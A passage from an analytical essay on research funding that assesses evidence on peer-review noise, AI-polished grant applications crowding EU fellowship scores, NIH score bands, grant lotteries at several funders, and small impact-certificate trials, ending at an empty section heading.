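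Wang's test can therefore show that averaging removes private noise, but it can't detect a shared error. A longer wait might help if researchers in the field eventually change their minds. With a three-year window, which left out the most recent papers, the panel mean's advantage over the draw was larger, at 11.1 points. But three years is a short time for a neglected line of research to prove itself. In Gillies's example, a research programme that succeeds against expectations takes 20 or 30 years.

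Lindner and Nakamura object more broadly to citations as a measure. Researchers often cite a paper because it supports their own argument, and they cite striking positive results much more than equally relevant small or negative ones. A careful study showing that a popular method fails could be valuable and still receive few citations.

Separate evidence gives some reason to worry that reviewers share errors. Wang cites a systematic review of 105 studies of grant peer review, which concluded that reviewers' judgments were at best weak predictors of later performance and that the clearest effect of review was a bias against innovative work. If that is right, the draw may do better than citation studies suggest, because some of the reviewers' judgment it discards is prejudice, though the same studies can't show how much.

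### When nearly every proposal scores well

AI-assisted writing may be making scores less useful. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. They link the change to the rapid adoption of language models, which can make a weak idea read like a strong one, and suggest lotteries as one response.

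The European Commission's table of scores for 2025 confirms the crowding. Across all panels, about 6% of the 16,836 eligible proposals scored below 70 and nearly half scored 90 or more. In the main physics panel, the funding line was 97, and about 300 of the 1,669 proposals scored between 94 and 97. Six years earlier, according to the Commission's *MSCA-IF-2019* table, the funding line in physics was 91.4, and 18.5% of proposals scored 90 or more, compared with 51.5% in 2025.

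Crowding makes a ranking less reliable if the noise stays the same. Suppose differences in merit spread the scores with a standard deviation of two points, and noise adds a standard deviation of one. Merit then accounts for 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the variance in scores. If polished writing halves the spread due to merit, the share falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. But if the noise halves as well, the share stays at 80% and the ranking is as reliable as before. AI could also make scores fairer by removing differences in prose that had nothing to do with the research. To find out whether rankings have become less reliable, the Commission would need to have two panels score the same proposals and check whether the panels agree less than they used to.

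It is also unclear how much of the change AI caused. The social scientist Kevin Munger notes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the distribution of scores was stable from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025. ChatGPT had been available since 2022, so AI explains the jump only if applicants adopted it quite suddenly or became much better at using it. The pool of applicants also changed. Science|Business reports in *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* that applications rose 64% in a year, which the Commission attributes to researchers based outside the EU. The success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%, which alone would have raised the funding line but doesn't explain why so few proposals now score below 70.

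The crowding also creates a problem for lotteries. If the Commission drew lots among all proposals that scored at least 70, almost 16,000 would compete for 1,610 fellowships, because that threshold would remove only about 1,000. Each proposal would have about a one in ten chance, and a draw is most likely to waste good information when the odds are that low. Raising the threshold to 90 would double the odds, but the Commission would again be relying on small differences in score, this time to decide which proposals enter the draw.

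A draw could also attract more applications. Munger points out that people who see a process as a lottery have a reason to buy as many tickets as they can. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders already rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Fang and Casadevall's limit of one application per researcher in each draw would therefore matter more now than when they proposed it.

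### Broad bands at the NIH

The NIH now accepts part of the argument against fine rankings. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (14 August 2026) describes scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability" and proposes to stop reporting them. Panels would still score each application they discuss, and the NIH would calculate an overall score. But applicants, programme staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see only one of three labels: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest.

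Programme staff would then recommend awards after reading the written critiques and considering the agency's priorities. The NIH would be responding to the same weakness in the scores as a lottery does, but with staff discretion instead of chance. If an institute can fund 10% of its applications and takes them all from the top band, its staff will choose two out of every five applications in that band. Their preferences may differ from the reviewers', which would help with errors that the reviewers share. But any preference the staff share will affect every choice they make within the band.

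The Society for Neuroscience (2026) made a similar objection in its reply of 5 October. It accepted that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but argued that they can still show an important difference between the top and bottom of a review group. It also argued that without scores, peer review would become mainly an eligibility check and administrative priorities would carry more weight. The evidence from Fang and colleagues partly supports the society, since grants in the top 2% did better than the others and the new label would hide which ones they were. The proposal also keeps one cutoff, at 25%, where a tiny difference in score would still change an application's label.

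Hiding the scores from staff would make later comparisons of scores with results somewhat fairer than those made so far, because staff could no longer use the score itself when choosing within a band. The NIH doesn't mention this benefit. The critiques would still influence staff, and they would still pick the low scorers they liked. The proper test, according to Lindner and Nakamura, requires a funder to choose projects at random from the whole range of scores. Drawing lots for even some of the awards in the "most competitive" band would provide that test for the range where most funding decisions fall, especially if the NIH judged the results by more than citations.

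## What grant lotteries have changed in practice

Grant lotteries began in New Zealand in 2013 and have since spread to many large funders, mostly for small grants. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) lists the Volkswagen Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Wellcome and the British Academy as users. Goldberg and colleagues add the European Research Council and Science Foundation Ireland. Some funders hold draws only occasionally. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels used one for eight of 134 applications.

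Much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. Barnett, a statistician who favours lotteries, co-wrote three of the studies below, and funders ran or commissioned several others.

### New Zealand's randomised comparison

The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support research that might transform a field. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 over up to two years, and the scheme takes about 2% of the council's annual spending. Applicants submit six pages without their names. Three panel members each decide whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and applications with at least two favourable assessments enter the lottery. A spreadsheet gives each one a random number, and the council funds them in order of those numbers until the money runs out.

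Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, give the numbers for the first seven rounds.

| Year | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 |

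The panels rejected 308 applications, and another 30 lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018 the council could afford to fund every application in the pool, so chance didn't affect which ones were funded. If panel members shared a prejudice, it could have affected about ten times as many rejections as the draw did.

The draw also created a natural experiment, because chance alone decided who won. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39). For citations, the ratio was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). The results are compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to nearly 40% more. Philip Clarke, a co-author, called them inconclusive and described the trial as a proof of concept in a summary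 from Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre.

The trial compares people who won money with people who didn't, after all of them had passed the same kind of screening. Even a precise result would therefore have shown only whether the grants made researchers more productive. Supporters of lotteries and of ranking disagree about whether the council would have chosen better projects by ranking the pool, which the trial can't test.

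To find that out, the council would have needed the panels to rank the pool before the draw. It could then have checked whether highly ranked winners did better than the other winners. The Explorer panels gave only yes or no answers, so the closest available test would compare projects that all three members approved with projects that two approved.

### A larger pool at the British Academy

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its £10,000 Small Research Grants since 2022. Its fellows check applications against a quality threshold, and the academy chooses at random among the roughly 60% that pass. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the latest round attracted more than 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before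 the change.

Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since applications to other funders also rose sharply in these years. To allow for this, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and found about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. The comparison is imperfect because fellowships attract people at particular career stages, but it is fairly good evidence that the lottery itself brought in more applicants.

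Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, had not expected this. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), he said that people who had ruled themselves out were now applying because the academy had signalled it was doing something radical.

A change in who applies can change who wins, even if the funder selects in the same way. Before the lottery, Asian and British Asian researchers submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards, so their success rate was (11/89) / (13/87), or about 0.83 times that of other applicants. They now submit 19% of applications. At the old relative success rate, that increase alone would have raised their share of awards to about 16%. Their actual share is 17%.

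| Group | Share of applications | Share of awards | Expected awards if only the pool had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or British Asian | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | 16% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% | 2.7% |
| All non-white applicants | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | 27% |

The first two rows use the academy's figures from April 2025, and the larger pool explains nearly all of the change in them. The third row uses figures that Shah gave three months earlier. In that row, the larger pool explains about half of the increase in awards, and a change in selection could account for the remaining seven percentage points. The two sets of figures may cover different rounds or count some groups differently, so it's unclear how much the new procedure changed selection.

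A draw could plausibly have this kind of effect. If one group's proposals pass the threshold as often as everyone else's but used to rank lower among those that passed, the group gains when the funder stops ranking. Any remaining gap must come from the threshold or from luck. The academy's figures on institutions add weak evidence of such an effect. The share of awards going to independent researchers and to those outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87% while the number of applications from outside those places did not change, but a two-point rise could easily be chance.

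For the problem of shared judgment, the research matters more than the researcher's background. New applicants may bring new ideas or may propose the same kinds of project as everyone else. Shah said that ideas that "go against the stream" had become more likely to win, but gave no figures. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and three years was too short to see their results. Barnett and Clarke are helping to analyse the results. The academy warned in *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* that later rounds might turn out differently.

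### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched 1000 Ideas in 2019 for research that ordinary reviewers might reject as too risky. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, evaluated it for the fund. The selection process works as follows:

1. Two members of the fund's scientific board score each anonymous application from 1 to 5 on its transformative potential and the suitability of its approach.
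2. Applications with a mean score of about 4 or more go into Group A. Those with a lower mean, but with more than two points between the scores, go into Group B. The rest go into Group C.
3. Two members of an international jury review each application in Group A. One juror may also volunteer to review an application from Group B or C.
4. The jury meets, recommends some applications for immediate funding and marks others as worthy of funding.
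5. The board draws a similar number of winners from the second set, using sealed letters.

Group B partly protects divisive proposals, a little like a golden ticket, but only if a juror volunteers to read them. In one recent call, the board put 50 to 60 of about 220 applications in Group A and around 10 in Group B. The chair of the jury worried that board members, who work in Austria, might recognise applicants despite the anonymity. The board's opinions also matter a good deal because most applications get no further than its first scores.

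Over five calls, 107 of 1,135 applications won grants, a success rate of 9.4%. The evaluation also gives the rate as 7.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.

Vingre and colleagues compared the programme with the fund's ordinary project grants. They measured how widely researchers' citations varied after the funding decision, adjusting for field, average trends and lasting differences between researchers. A funder would expect risky research to produce a wide spread, because some projects fail and a few do very well.

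| Applicants | Spread for ordinary grants | Spread for 1000 Ideas | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 2.45 | 3.01 | below 0.001 |
| Unfunded | 2.52 | 2.97 | 0.30 |

Vingre and colleagues conclude that the funding produced the wider spread in citations, because the difference among unfunded applicants was not statistically significant. But that difference was 0.45, almost as large as the 0.56 among funded applicants, so the 1000 Ideas programme seems mainly to attract researchers whose citations vary a lot.

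The wider spread also doesn't show what effect the lottery itself had. The 1000 Ideas grants are smaller than ordinary ones and last two years instead of four. Their applicants are anonymous, and the fund asks for ideas that may fail. Any of these differences could change who applies and what they do with the money. Some winners also never entered the draw, because they were the jury's first choices.

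The same problem affects the evaluation's clearest positive result. After the decision, funded applicants' papers drew on a wider range of fields than unfunded applicants' papers, by 0.027 on an index with a standard deviation of 0.156, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. The grants may well have caused this difference, but both the jury's choices and the draw's winners received them.

### Whether the Austrian draw favoured novelty

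The evaluation's strongest claim about the lottery is that it increased the chances of funding for researchers with more novel records. Vingre repeats this in *Funding high-risk research*, saying that the lottery "changes what gets funded". If that were right, lotteries would have a measurable advantage in funding the kind of research that shared judgment is supposed to suppress.

The claim comes from regressions that estimate how an applicant's chance of funding varied with five features of their earlier papers. *Disruption* measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. *Semantic distance* measures how much a paper's text differs from earlier work. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of funding, in percentage points, when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

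| Feature of earlier papers | Applications outside the draw | Applications in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Citation impact | −0.2 | −15.8 |
| Range of fields | −2.0 | +10.5 |
| Disruption | −0.4 | +52.6 |
| Semantic distance | −2.0 | +3.3 |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0 | −30.9 |

Sealed letters contain no information about an applicant's citations or range of fields, so in a fair draw the true value of every figure in the right-hand column should be zero. Vingre and colleagues instead read the column as a sign that the lottery gives novelty more weight. If the draw really gave interdisciplinary researchers an extra ten percentage points, it would be biased, and the fund would need to fix it.

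Luck is the most obvious explanation for the figures. Roughly half of the 107 winners came from the draw, and the small number of entrants limits what the analysis can show, according to the evaluation. For example, if the estimated effect for disruption were constant, a researcher one standard deviation above average would be 2 × 52.6 = 105 percentage points more likely to win than one a standard deviation below, which is impossible.

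Luck may not explain everything, however. Two of the five figures, for citation impact and range of fields, are statistically significant at the 5% level. If the five tests were independent, a fair draw would produce two or more such results only about 2% of the time. But the features are related, which makes a cluster of false positives more likely, and the usual tests can overstate significance with so few entrants. How the researchers assembled their data may also have contributed to these results.

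Their main data-cleaning rule could create a false pattern because it keeps only the first successful application from anyone who ever won a 1000 Ideas grant. A researcher who lost the draw in 2021, resubmitted and won in 2022 would appear only as a winner. The remaining losers are people who never won later, and they may differ from the winners even though each draw was fair. The odds in the draw may also have varied from year to year. If entrants in a year with better odds happened to have broader publication records, breadth would appear to help applicants win unless the model accounted for the year.

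The appendix also doesn't say exactly which applications are "Selected in Lottery", its label for those in the draw. The label presumably covers every application entered. If it covered only the winners, every application in that group would have succeeded and the model would have nothing to explain.

The text describes a comparison among fundable proposals, but the main regressions include 792 applications. The board typically puts only about a quarter of applications in Group A, so most of the 792 must have been rejected before any draw. The left-hand column therefore mainly compares the jury's outright winners with applicants whom the board or jury had rejected.

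That column may be the more useful part of the analysis. It suggests the reviewers slightly disfavoured applicants whose earlier work combined many fields. Since they didn't know who the applicants were, they must have been reacting to something in the proposals. They may have shared a prejudice against unfamiliar combinations, or the proposals may have been weaker.

A survey of applicants also gives little support to the idea that the draw selected the boldest projects. Among those whom the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their project was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. Only 30 people answered in the first group and 39 in the second, so the difference between them is uncertain. If anything, it suggests that the jury was willing to choose risky projects itself.

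The fund could better test whether the lottery increases novelty by asking the jury to rank the proposals in the pool before the draw, then comparing the jury's top choices with the whole pool. Winners drawn at random resemble the pool on average, so if the pool is more novel than the jury's top choices, the lottery increases novelty. The funder can measure the increase without waiting for many draws.

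### Whether applicants accept a draw

Of the applicants who answered the New Zealand survey, 63% favoured the lottery for Explorer Grants, 25% opposed it and the rest were unsure. For other types of grant, 40% favoured a lottery and 37% opposed it. Several respondents wanted the council to fund outstanding proposals first and use a draw only for the rest, which is the three-tier design that other funders use.

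Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of funded respondents found the lottery acceptable, compared with 44% of those the panel had declined. Funded applicants were also much more likely to respond. If nonrespondents felt the same way as respondents with the same result, support among everyone invited from those years would be about 50% instead of the 55% in the sample.

The Austrian survey found a similar gap. Among respondents, 81% of awardees and 57% of unfunded applicants considered the lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas. Weighting the two groups by their actual size gives an overall acceptance of about 60%. Anonymity was more popular, at 97% of awardees and 85% of unfunded applicants. About half of each group thought the lottery increased the risk of funding poor projects, and evaluations of the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme found similar worries about quality.

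Only 60% of awardees and 48% of unfunded applicants in Austria said they had known about the lottery when they applied, so some were judging a procedure they had known little about. The FWF doesn't tell winners whether they were chosen by the jury or by lot, which protects those chosen by lot from losing prestige. In its response to the evaluation, the FWF promised to explain the procedure more clearly. It will keep the lottery as an option and adapt its use to the competition and the quality of applications, but it sees limits to using it for large, long-term grants.

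Shah reports anecdotal support for Fang and Casadevall's prediction that applicants would rather lose by bad luck than on merit. Early-career academics who lost the British Academy's draw could tell their universities that they had passed the quality test. Only five people who had lost the draw replied to the New Zealand survey, too few to confirm the prediction. Three of them accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, but none wanted it for other types of grant.

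A small trial at the University of Leeds shows how a worry about appearances can undermine a draw. Davies and Ingram's *Sceptics and champions* describes how the university allocated money for projects to improve its research culture. Of 26 new applications, reviewers rejected 14, funded six outright and sent six to a draw for one remaining grant. The organisers then checked the diversity of the winning teams, and would have rerun the draw if it had favoured a privileged group. They didn't need to, but a draw with that condition does not give every entrant the same chance. Three of the 12 applicants who answered a survey said that the use of chance had put them off.

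### Reviewers' time and applicants' time

Goldberg and colleagues note that many funders give shorter deliberations as a reason for adopting lotteries. But when the Research on Research Institute interviewed leaders from six funders, those who had held draws considered the time saved "negligible", according to Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021). A lottery might shorten the discussion of marginal proposals, but someone still had to read every application.

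One leader said that the lottery had cost more to set up. Reviewers took longer to decide which proposals belonged in the draw than they would have taken to pick the best ones. They also had to find any proposal so bad that funding it would embarrass the organisation. Ranking requires less care with weak proposals, because one that slips through the first stage is unlikely to reach the top.

The Leeds trial used 14 reviewers instead of 20, and all of them finished their reviews. In the previous year, three reviewers had left 15 reviews incomplete. But the university also changed the review form at the same time. Reviewers had previously scored ten criteria from 0 to 2 and then attended a full panel meeting. In the trial, pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions. The simpler form probably explains most of the improvement, and a university could use it without a lottery.

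A lottery can also increase the total work if it attracts more applications. The British Academy's applications rose from about 600 to 1,100, so its fellows would have spent more time overall unless they spent at least 45% less on each one. The Leverhulme Trust, which helps to pay for the scheme, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but neither organisation reports the hours they spent.

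Applicants seem to save little time either. In the New Zealand survey, 75% said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent, and only 16% said they had spent less. The median application took ten days. Gross and Bergstrom's theory might lead funders to hope for a larger saving, but the panels rejected 78% of applications, so researchers still had a strong reason to polish their proposals before the draw. A lottery should save more effort when the panel review is easy to pass.

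Lotteries also reduce the work of resubmitting, though this saving is smaller. Among Austrian applicants who lost the draw and applied again, 17% sent exactly the same proposal and 24% made only superficial changes. Applicants learn nothing from losing a draw about what to improve, so they have no reason to start again.

The largest estimated saving comes from a German scheme that holds the lottery before peer review. The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education runs Freiraum, a programme for new approaches to teaching. Luebber, Krach and colleagues studied its 2024 round in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025). Applicants sent a description of at most 1,500 characters, and a lottery selected 500 of the 5,792 eligible entries. The selected applicants could then submit a full proposal of up to 9,000 characters. Reviewers received 461 proposals,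 and the foundation funded 152.

Luebber and colleagues put the cost of the whole process at €4.19 million, or about 8% of the €50 million available. They estimated that full proposals from everyone willing to write one would have cost €13.13 million, so the lottery saved 68%. These figures depend on surveys with low response rates. The estimate that each full proposal took the applicant and any collaborators about 72 hours comes from a survey that only 82 people answered. The comparison also assumes that everyone who said they were willing to apply would have done so.

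Each short entry took an average of almost 11 hours, including collaborators' time. The 6,033 entries together took about 65,000 hours, roughly twice the time that went into the 461 full proposals. A funder that wanted most of the time savings would need to keep the first stage very short and discourage applicants from discussing it at length.

Women made up 38.0% of the people funded in 2022 and about 47% in each of the two years with a lottery. Their share of applicants also rose, from 40.8% to about 45%. The 2022 round was first-come, first-served, with the portal closing after a fixed number of applications, which may have favoured people who could write a proposal quickly. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a lottery differs from ordinary peer review. The increase in women's share of awards was also barely significant, even on one-sided tests.

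A funder can save a great deal of work by holding the draw before the review, but it gives up most of the protection against shared error because reviewers still make the final choice. In the example with twenty A proposals, twenty equally good B proposals and ten grants, suppose the funder draws twenty of the forty and reviewers then rank them. On average, half of those drawn use approach B. But if every reviewer slightly prefers A, B proposals are funded only when fewer than ten A proposals are drawn. B proposals therefore receive an average of 0.6 grants, compared with five if all forty proposals pass a screen and the draw comes last.

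Half of Freiraum's applicants preferred the lottery-first procedure, and nearly half preferred ordinary review. Applicants liked the lighter workload, but only about a quarter thought the lottery would lead to better projects.

### Looking for shared error

None of these trials directly measured whether a lottery funds good research that reviewers wrongly reject. An analysis by the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a British funder, comes closest. In 2023, NERC introduced a scheme called Pushing the Frontiers, which funds the highest-rated proposals outright and draws lots among those in the next tier.

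NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compares the success of different demographic groups. Under both the new scheme and its predecessors, men, white applicants and people who had not declared a disability did better than others. The gaps were smaller under the new scheme, but the change was not statistically significant.

NERC then worked out what would have happened if it had repeated the same draw many times. This separates the effect of the procedure from the effect of chance in a single draw.

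| Gap in success rate | Typical draw | Actual draw |
|---|---|---|
| Between men and women | about 4 points | about 2 points |
| Between white and other applicants | about 12 points | about 9 points |
| Between people without and with a declared disability | about 8 points | about 7 points |

The actual draw happened to favour all three disadvantaged groups, so some of the apparent improvement was luck that the next draw could reverse. A funder that reports only the winners of one draw, as most do, can easily mistake such luck for a change in selection.

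NERC also simulated wider draws, one that included the top tier and another that included every proposal reviewers had judged fundable. Even the widest draw would have done little to reduce the gaps, so most of the gaps must have arisen earlier, when reviewers decided which proposals were fundable. Universities may have contributed to the gaps, or hidden part of them, because NERC limits applications and universities often choose which ones to submit.

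A gap in success rates does not prove prejudice, since the analysis has no independent measure of the proposals' merit. The analysis also concerns applicants' backgrounds, whereas a shared scientific error concerns their ideas. But a funder could study ideas the same way, by labelling past proposals as approach A or B and calculating how many grants each approach would have won under the old ranking and under lotteries that included more or fewer proposals. If B ranks poorly but is common in the fundable pool, a lottery would help it. If B rarely reaches the pool, the funder should look at the screening first.

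This calculation needs only old scores and labels, so a funder could do it before holding a lottery. It would show how far a draw could change the balance between approaches, but not whether the reviewers had been wrong to prefer A. To find that out, the funder would need to fund some proposals from both approaches and have people outside the original circle of reviewers judge the results.

Errors in the screening are even harder to detect. New Zealand's trial followed researchers whose proposals had passed the panel, so it provided no evidence about the 308 applications that had not. Detecting such errors would require the test that Lindner and Nakamura describe, which funds proposals at random across the whole range of scores, excluding any that might do harm.

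## Whether impact certificates have brought in independent judgment

An impact market can correct grantmakers' shared mistakes only if investors back projects that grantmakers reject and someone later buys the results. Philanthropists have tried impact certificates on a small scale since 2015. The main rounds differed in who supplied the early money, whether a grantmaker had already rejected the projects, and who made the final judgment.

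| Round | Early money | Had a grantmaker refused the projects? | Who judged the results | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Purchase, 2015 | None, because the work was finished | Not as a condition | Two organisers and two other buyers | About $5,000 by December |
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $33,220 | No | Five judges | About $31,000 |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | About $50,000 | Yes | Five funders | No announced purchases |

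### Finished work in 2015

Christiano ran the first trial, the Impact Purchase, with Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI. In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, they asked for proposals and invited others to buy certificates alongside them. Sellers offered work they had already done, so nobody had to invest in it beforehand.

The first round drew eight submissions, according to the Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). Christiano and Grace set three aside as too hard to evaluate, including one for mentoring. They paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn about whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel that has drawn many people into effective altruism. Habryka later planned Lightcone Commons.

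Their valuations were rough. For the blog post, they guessed that groups close to effective altruism moved $500,000 a year through donation matching, and that fully understanding the subject would improve this by $6,000 a year. They credited the post with a thirtieth of that understanding and counted three years of benefits, which gave $6,000 × 3 / 30 = $600. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, which came to about $5,000. They used these figures only to compare projects, and paid higher prices.

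In both calculations, the buyers valued a project by how much giving it would stimulate within effective altruism. They put a 90-minute computing class for young children at about $5 on this measure. A common unit makes different projects comparable, but this one favours work that helps the movement grow. The buyers could see what each project had done, but they valued it using an assumption that most of their colleagues would have shared.

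Two more buyers joined the Impact Purchase in its third round (*Impact purchase round 3*): Larks, who later took part in the S-process, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later warned that impact markets could reward harmful projects. Together they spent $1,600, including $700 on certificates that Christiano and Grace resold.

The buyers disagreed about how much projects were worth. Christiano and Grace paid $1,700 for a seventieth of the work of founding an effective altruism group in Melbourne, which valued the whole at $119,000. Cotton-Barratt paid $200 for 0.4% of it, which valued the whole at $50,000. Larks thought much more highly of a thesis chapter on moral enhancement than Christiano did, but did not buy any of it. Having several buyers added some independent opinion, but all of them came from the movement whose growth they were pricing.

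Some of the impact of finished work was still to come. Christiano and Grace valued a new group in Madison at about $1,000 and expected later estimates to be higher on average, because they preferred to buy once the effects were easier to assess. By December the Impact Purchase (2015) had spent half of its planned $10,000. For the last round, the organisers dropped the rules that encouraged sellers to state honest prices, which had made the process much more burdensome for everyone. Sellers would instead name a price and haggle if necessary.

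### Investors and judges in 2023

The next trial had investors. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), and the prediction market company Manifold Markets promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Manifund began as the platform for this trial. ACX's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation.

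At those prices, 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. Alexander and Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold who later left to work on Manifund, thought some good projects had done too badly. They raised their offers for two, increasing the total from $21,125 to $31,125 and bringing the number of profitable projects to three.

| Project | Investment | Offer for the investor's share |
|---|---|---|
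| Rationality workshops at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| Student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Calculator for sizing bets on Manifold | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| Study of forecasts about long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

No grantmaker had refused these projects, so the round didn't test whether investors would fund a rejected idea. Investors and judges did disagree, however. The project that raised the most money, $8,000, was a plan to subsidise real-money betting on Polymarket, another prediction market. The judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there. But according to Chen's comments on Astral Codex Ten, $7,400 of that money came from a relative of the founder. The relative provided 22% of the early money in the whole round, probably more out of family loyalty than from an independent view of forecasting.

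Alexander considered the disagreement damning because investors were supposed to anticipate what the judges would value. But to correct errors that funders share, a market needs investors who disagree with the judges and turn out to be right, and here the judges' opinion was the only measure of who was right. Alexander accepted that investors had in effect been asked to "predict Scott and Austin and a few other people's preferences".

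One commenter proposed that judges publish a first impression of every project before investors commit. An early note about the Polymarket plan might have saved $8,000. Alexander replied that writing hundreds of notes would take longer than choosing grants the usual way. The notes would also discourage investors from backing anything the judges disliked, which would make the market less useful as a check on the judges.

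Investors could miss good projects too. None of them backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The founder went ahead without investment, and the organisers later valued the site at $6,000. An ordinary grant for the cost of the work would have avoided the argument about its price.

### From a $300 sale to a $7,500 verdict

The most profitable certificate came from Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland and planned workshops there on rationality and effective altruism. An investor, Benjamin Cosman, bought the whole certificate for $300. Morawski expected about ten students, but 60 came, and some asked for an advanced class.

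Judging what this was worth took more guesswork. Alexander imagined the workshops running for three years and 5% of the students becoming committed members of the movement, which would be 60 × 3 × 5% = 9 people. About half might have joined anyway. Of the remaining four or so, one might pledge a tenth of their income to charity and another might have a good career at a useful organisation. Alexander valued each of those two at $100,000, which adds up to $200,000, but then suggested $100,000 for the whole project.

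Alexander did not trust the result, since the same reasoning would make teaching and recruitment look far better than every other kind of grant. The workshops also had little to do with forecasting. Most judges settled on between $5,000 and $10,000, and the median was $7,500. Cosman made 25 times the original investment. Morawski had sold the whole certificate, so he earned nothing from the judges' decision, though Alexander offered to consider covering some of Morawski's other expenses.

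One commenter thought it close to parody for a panel of rationalists to declare that teaching rationalism was hugely valuable without waiting for final outcomes. Alexander answered that a year-long class of 60 was far more than anyone had expected, and that following the students into their careers would have taken too long for a test. The answer is reasonable about attendance, because the judges knew that students had come, which a reviewer could only have guessed in advance. But the judges still had to estimate how much good the students would do, and for that they relied on beliefs they probably held before the workshops began.

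### One enthusiast and a median

Devansh Mehta's project divided the judges most. Mehta was using hypercerts, which are digital impact certificates, to build a market for investigative journalism in India. The Ethereum Foundation had given Mehta a fellowship, and Gitcoin and the Plurality Institute had given the project grants.

One judge, Marcus Abramovitch, valued the project at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges had assigned to all 18 projects together. He believed that Mehta had built the first working market in which people could issue certificates and funders could buy them, and saw a 5% to 10% chance that it would prove worth over $1 million. Four judges gave low figures. Chen thought $50,000 was absurd for design mock-ups and some supporting code, and Alexander found the reasons for using a blockchain weak. The median valuation was $1,000.

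The price was the median of five valuations, which stays the same however high the top two go, so Abramovitch's enthusiasm had no effect on it. A golden ticket or an S-process budget would have let Abramovitch act on that enthusiasm. A market with several independent buyers would have too, if one of them had agreed with Abramovitch.

Alexander felt that the round had failed Mehta, because the project was unfinished and the judges had resorted to predicting its outcome. Mehta and the main investor could therefore refuse the $1,000, keep their certificates and return later, when Alexander would pay nothing for a failure and up to $10,000 for a success. The cap made waiting a poor bet even for someone who believed in the project. If only the outcomes that Abramovitch hoped for earned the full $10,000, waiting was worth between $500 and $1,000 on average, though smaller successes would have raised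 that figure.

Abramovitch also admitted that the market handled only small Indian projects and that few funders were joining. Hypercerts make claims easier to record, but they don't create the demand that Mehta's market lacked.

### Small rounds with few investors

Manifund tried certificates in several other settings. It persuaded only five entrants in an AI essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to issue certificates, and none of them won. Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10 and noted that an essay is already finished by the time anyone can invest in it. A later contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, attracted no investors.

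The Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, paid $16,000 to 12 projects that served Manifold's users. Its judges made offers every month, hoping to give investors faster feedback. Each offer covered only the work done so far, so certificate holders always expected a better one and accepted nothing until the last round. The judges also lost interest, and the final verdicts came a month late. The best projects had received no early investment, so Manifund (2024) concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

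### A second chance for rejected applications

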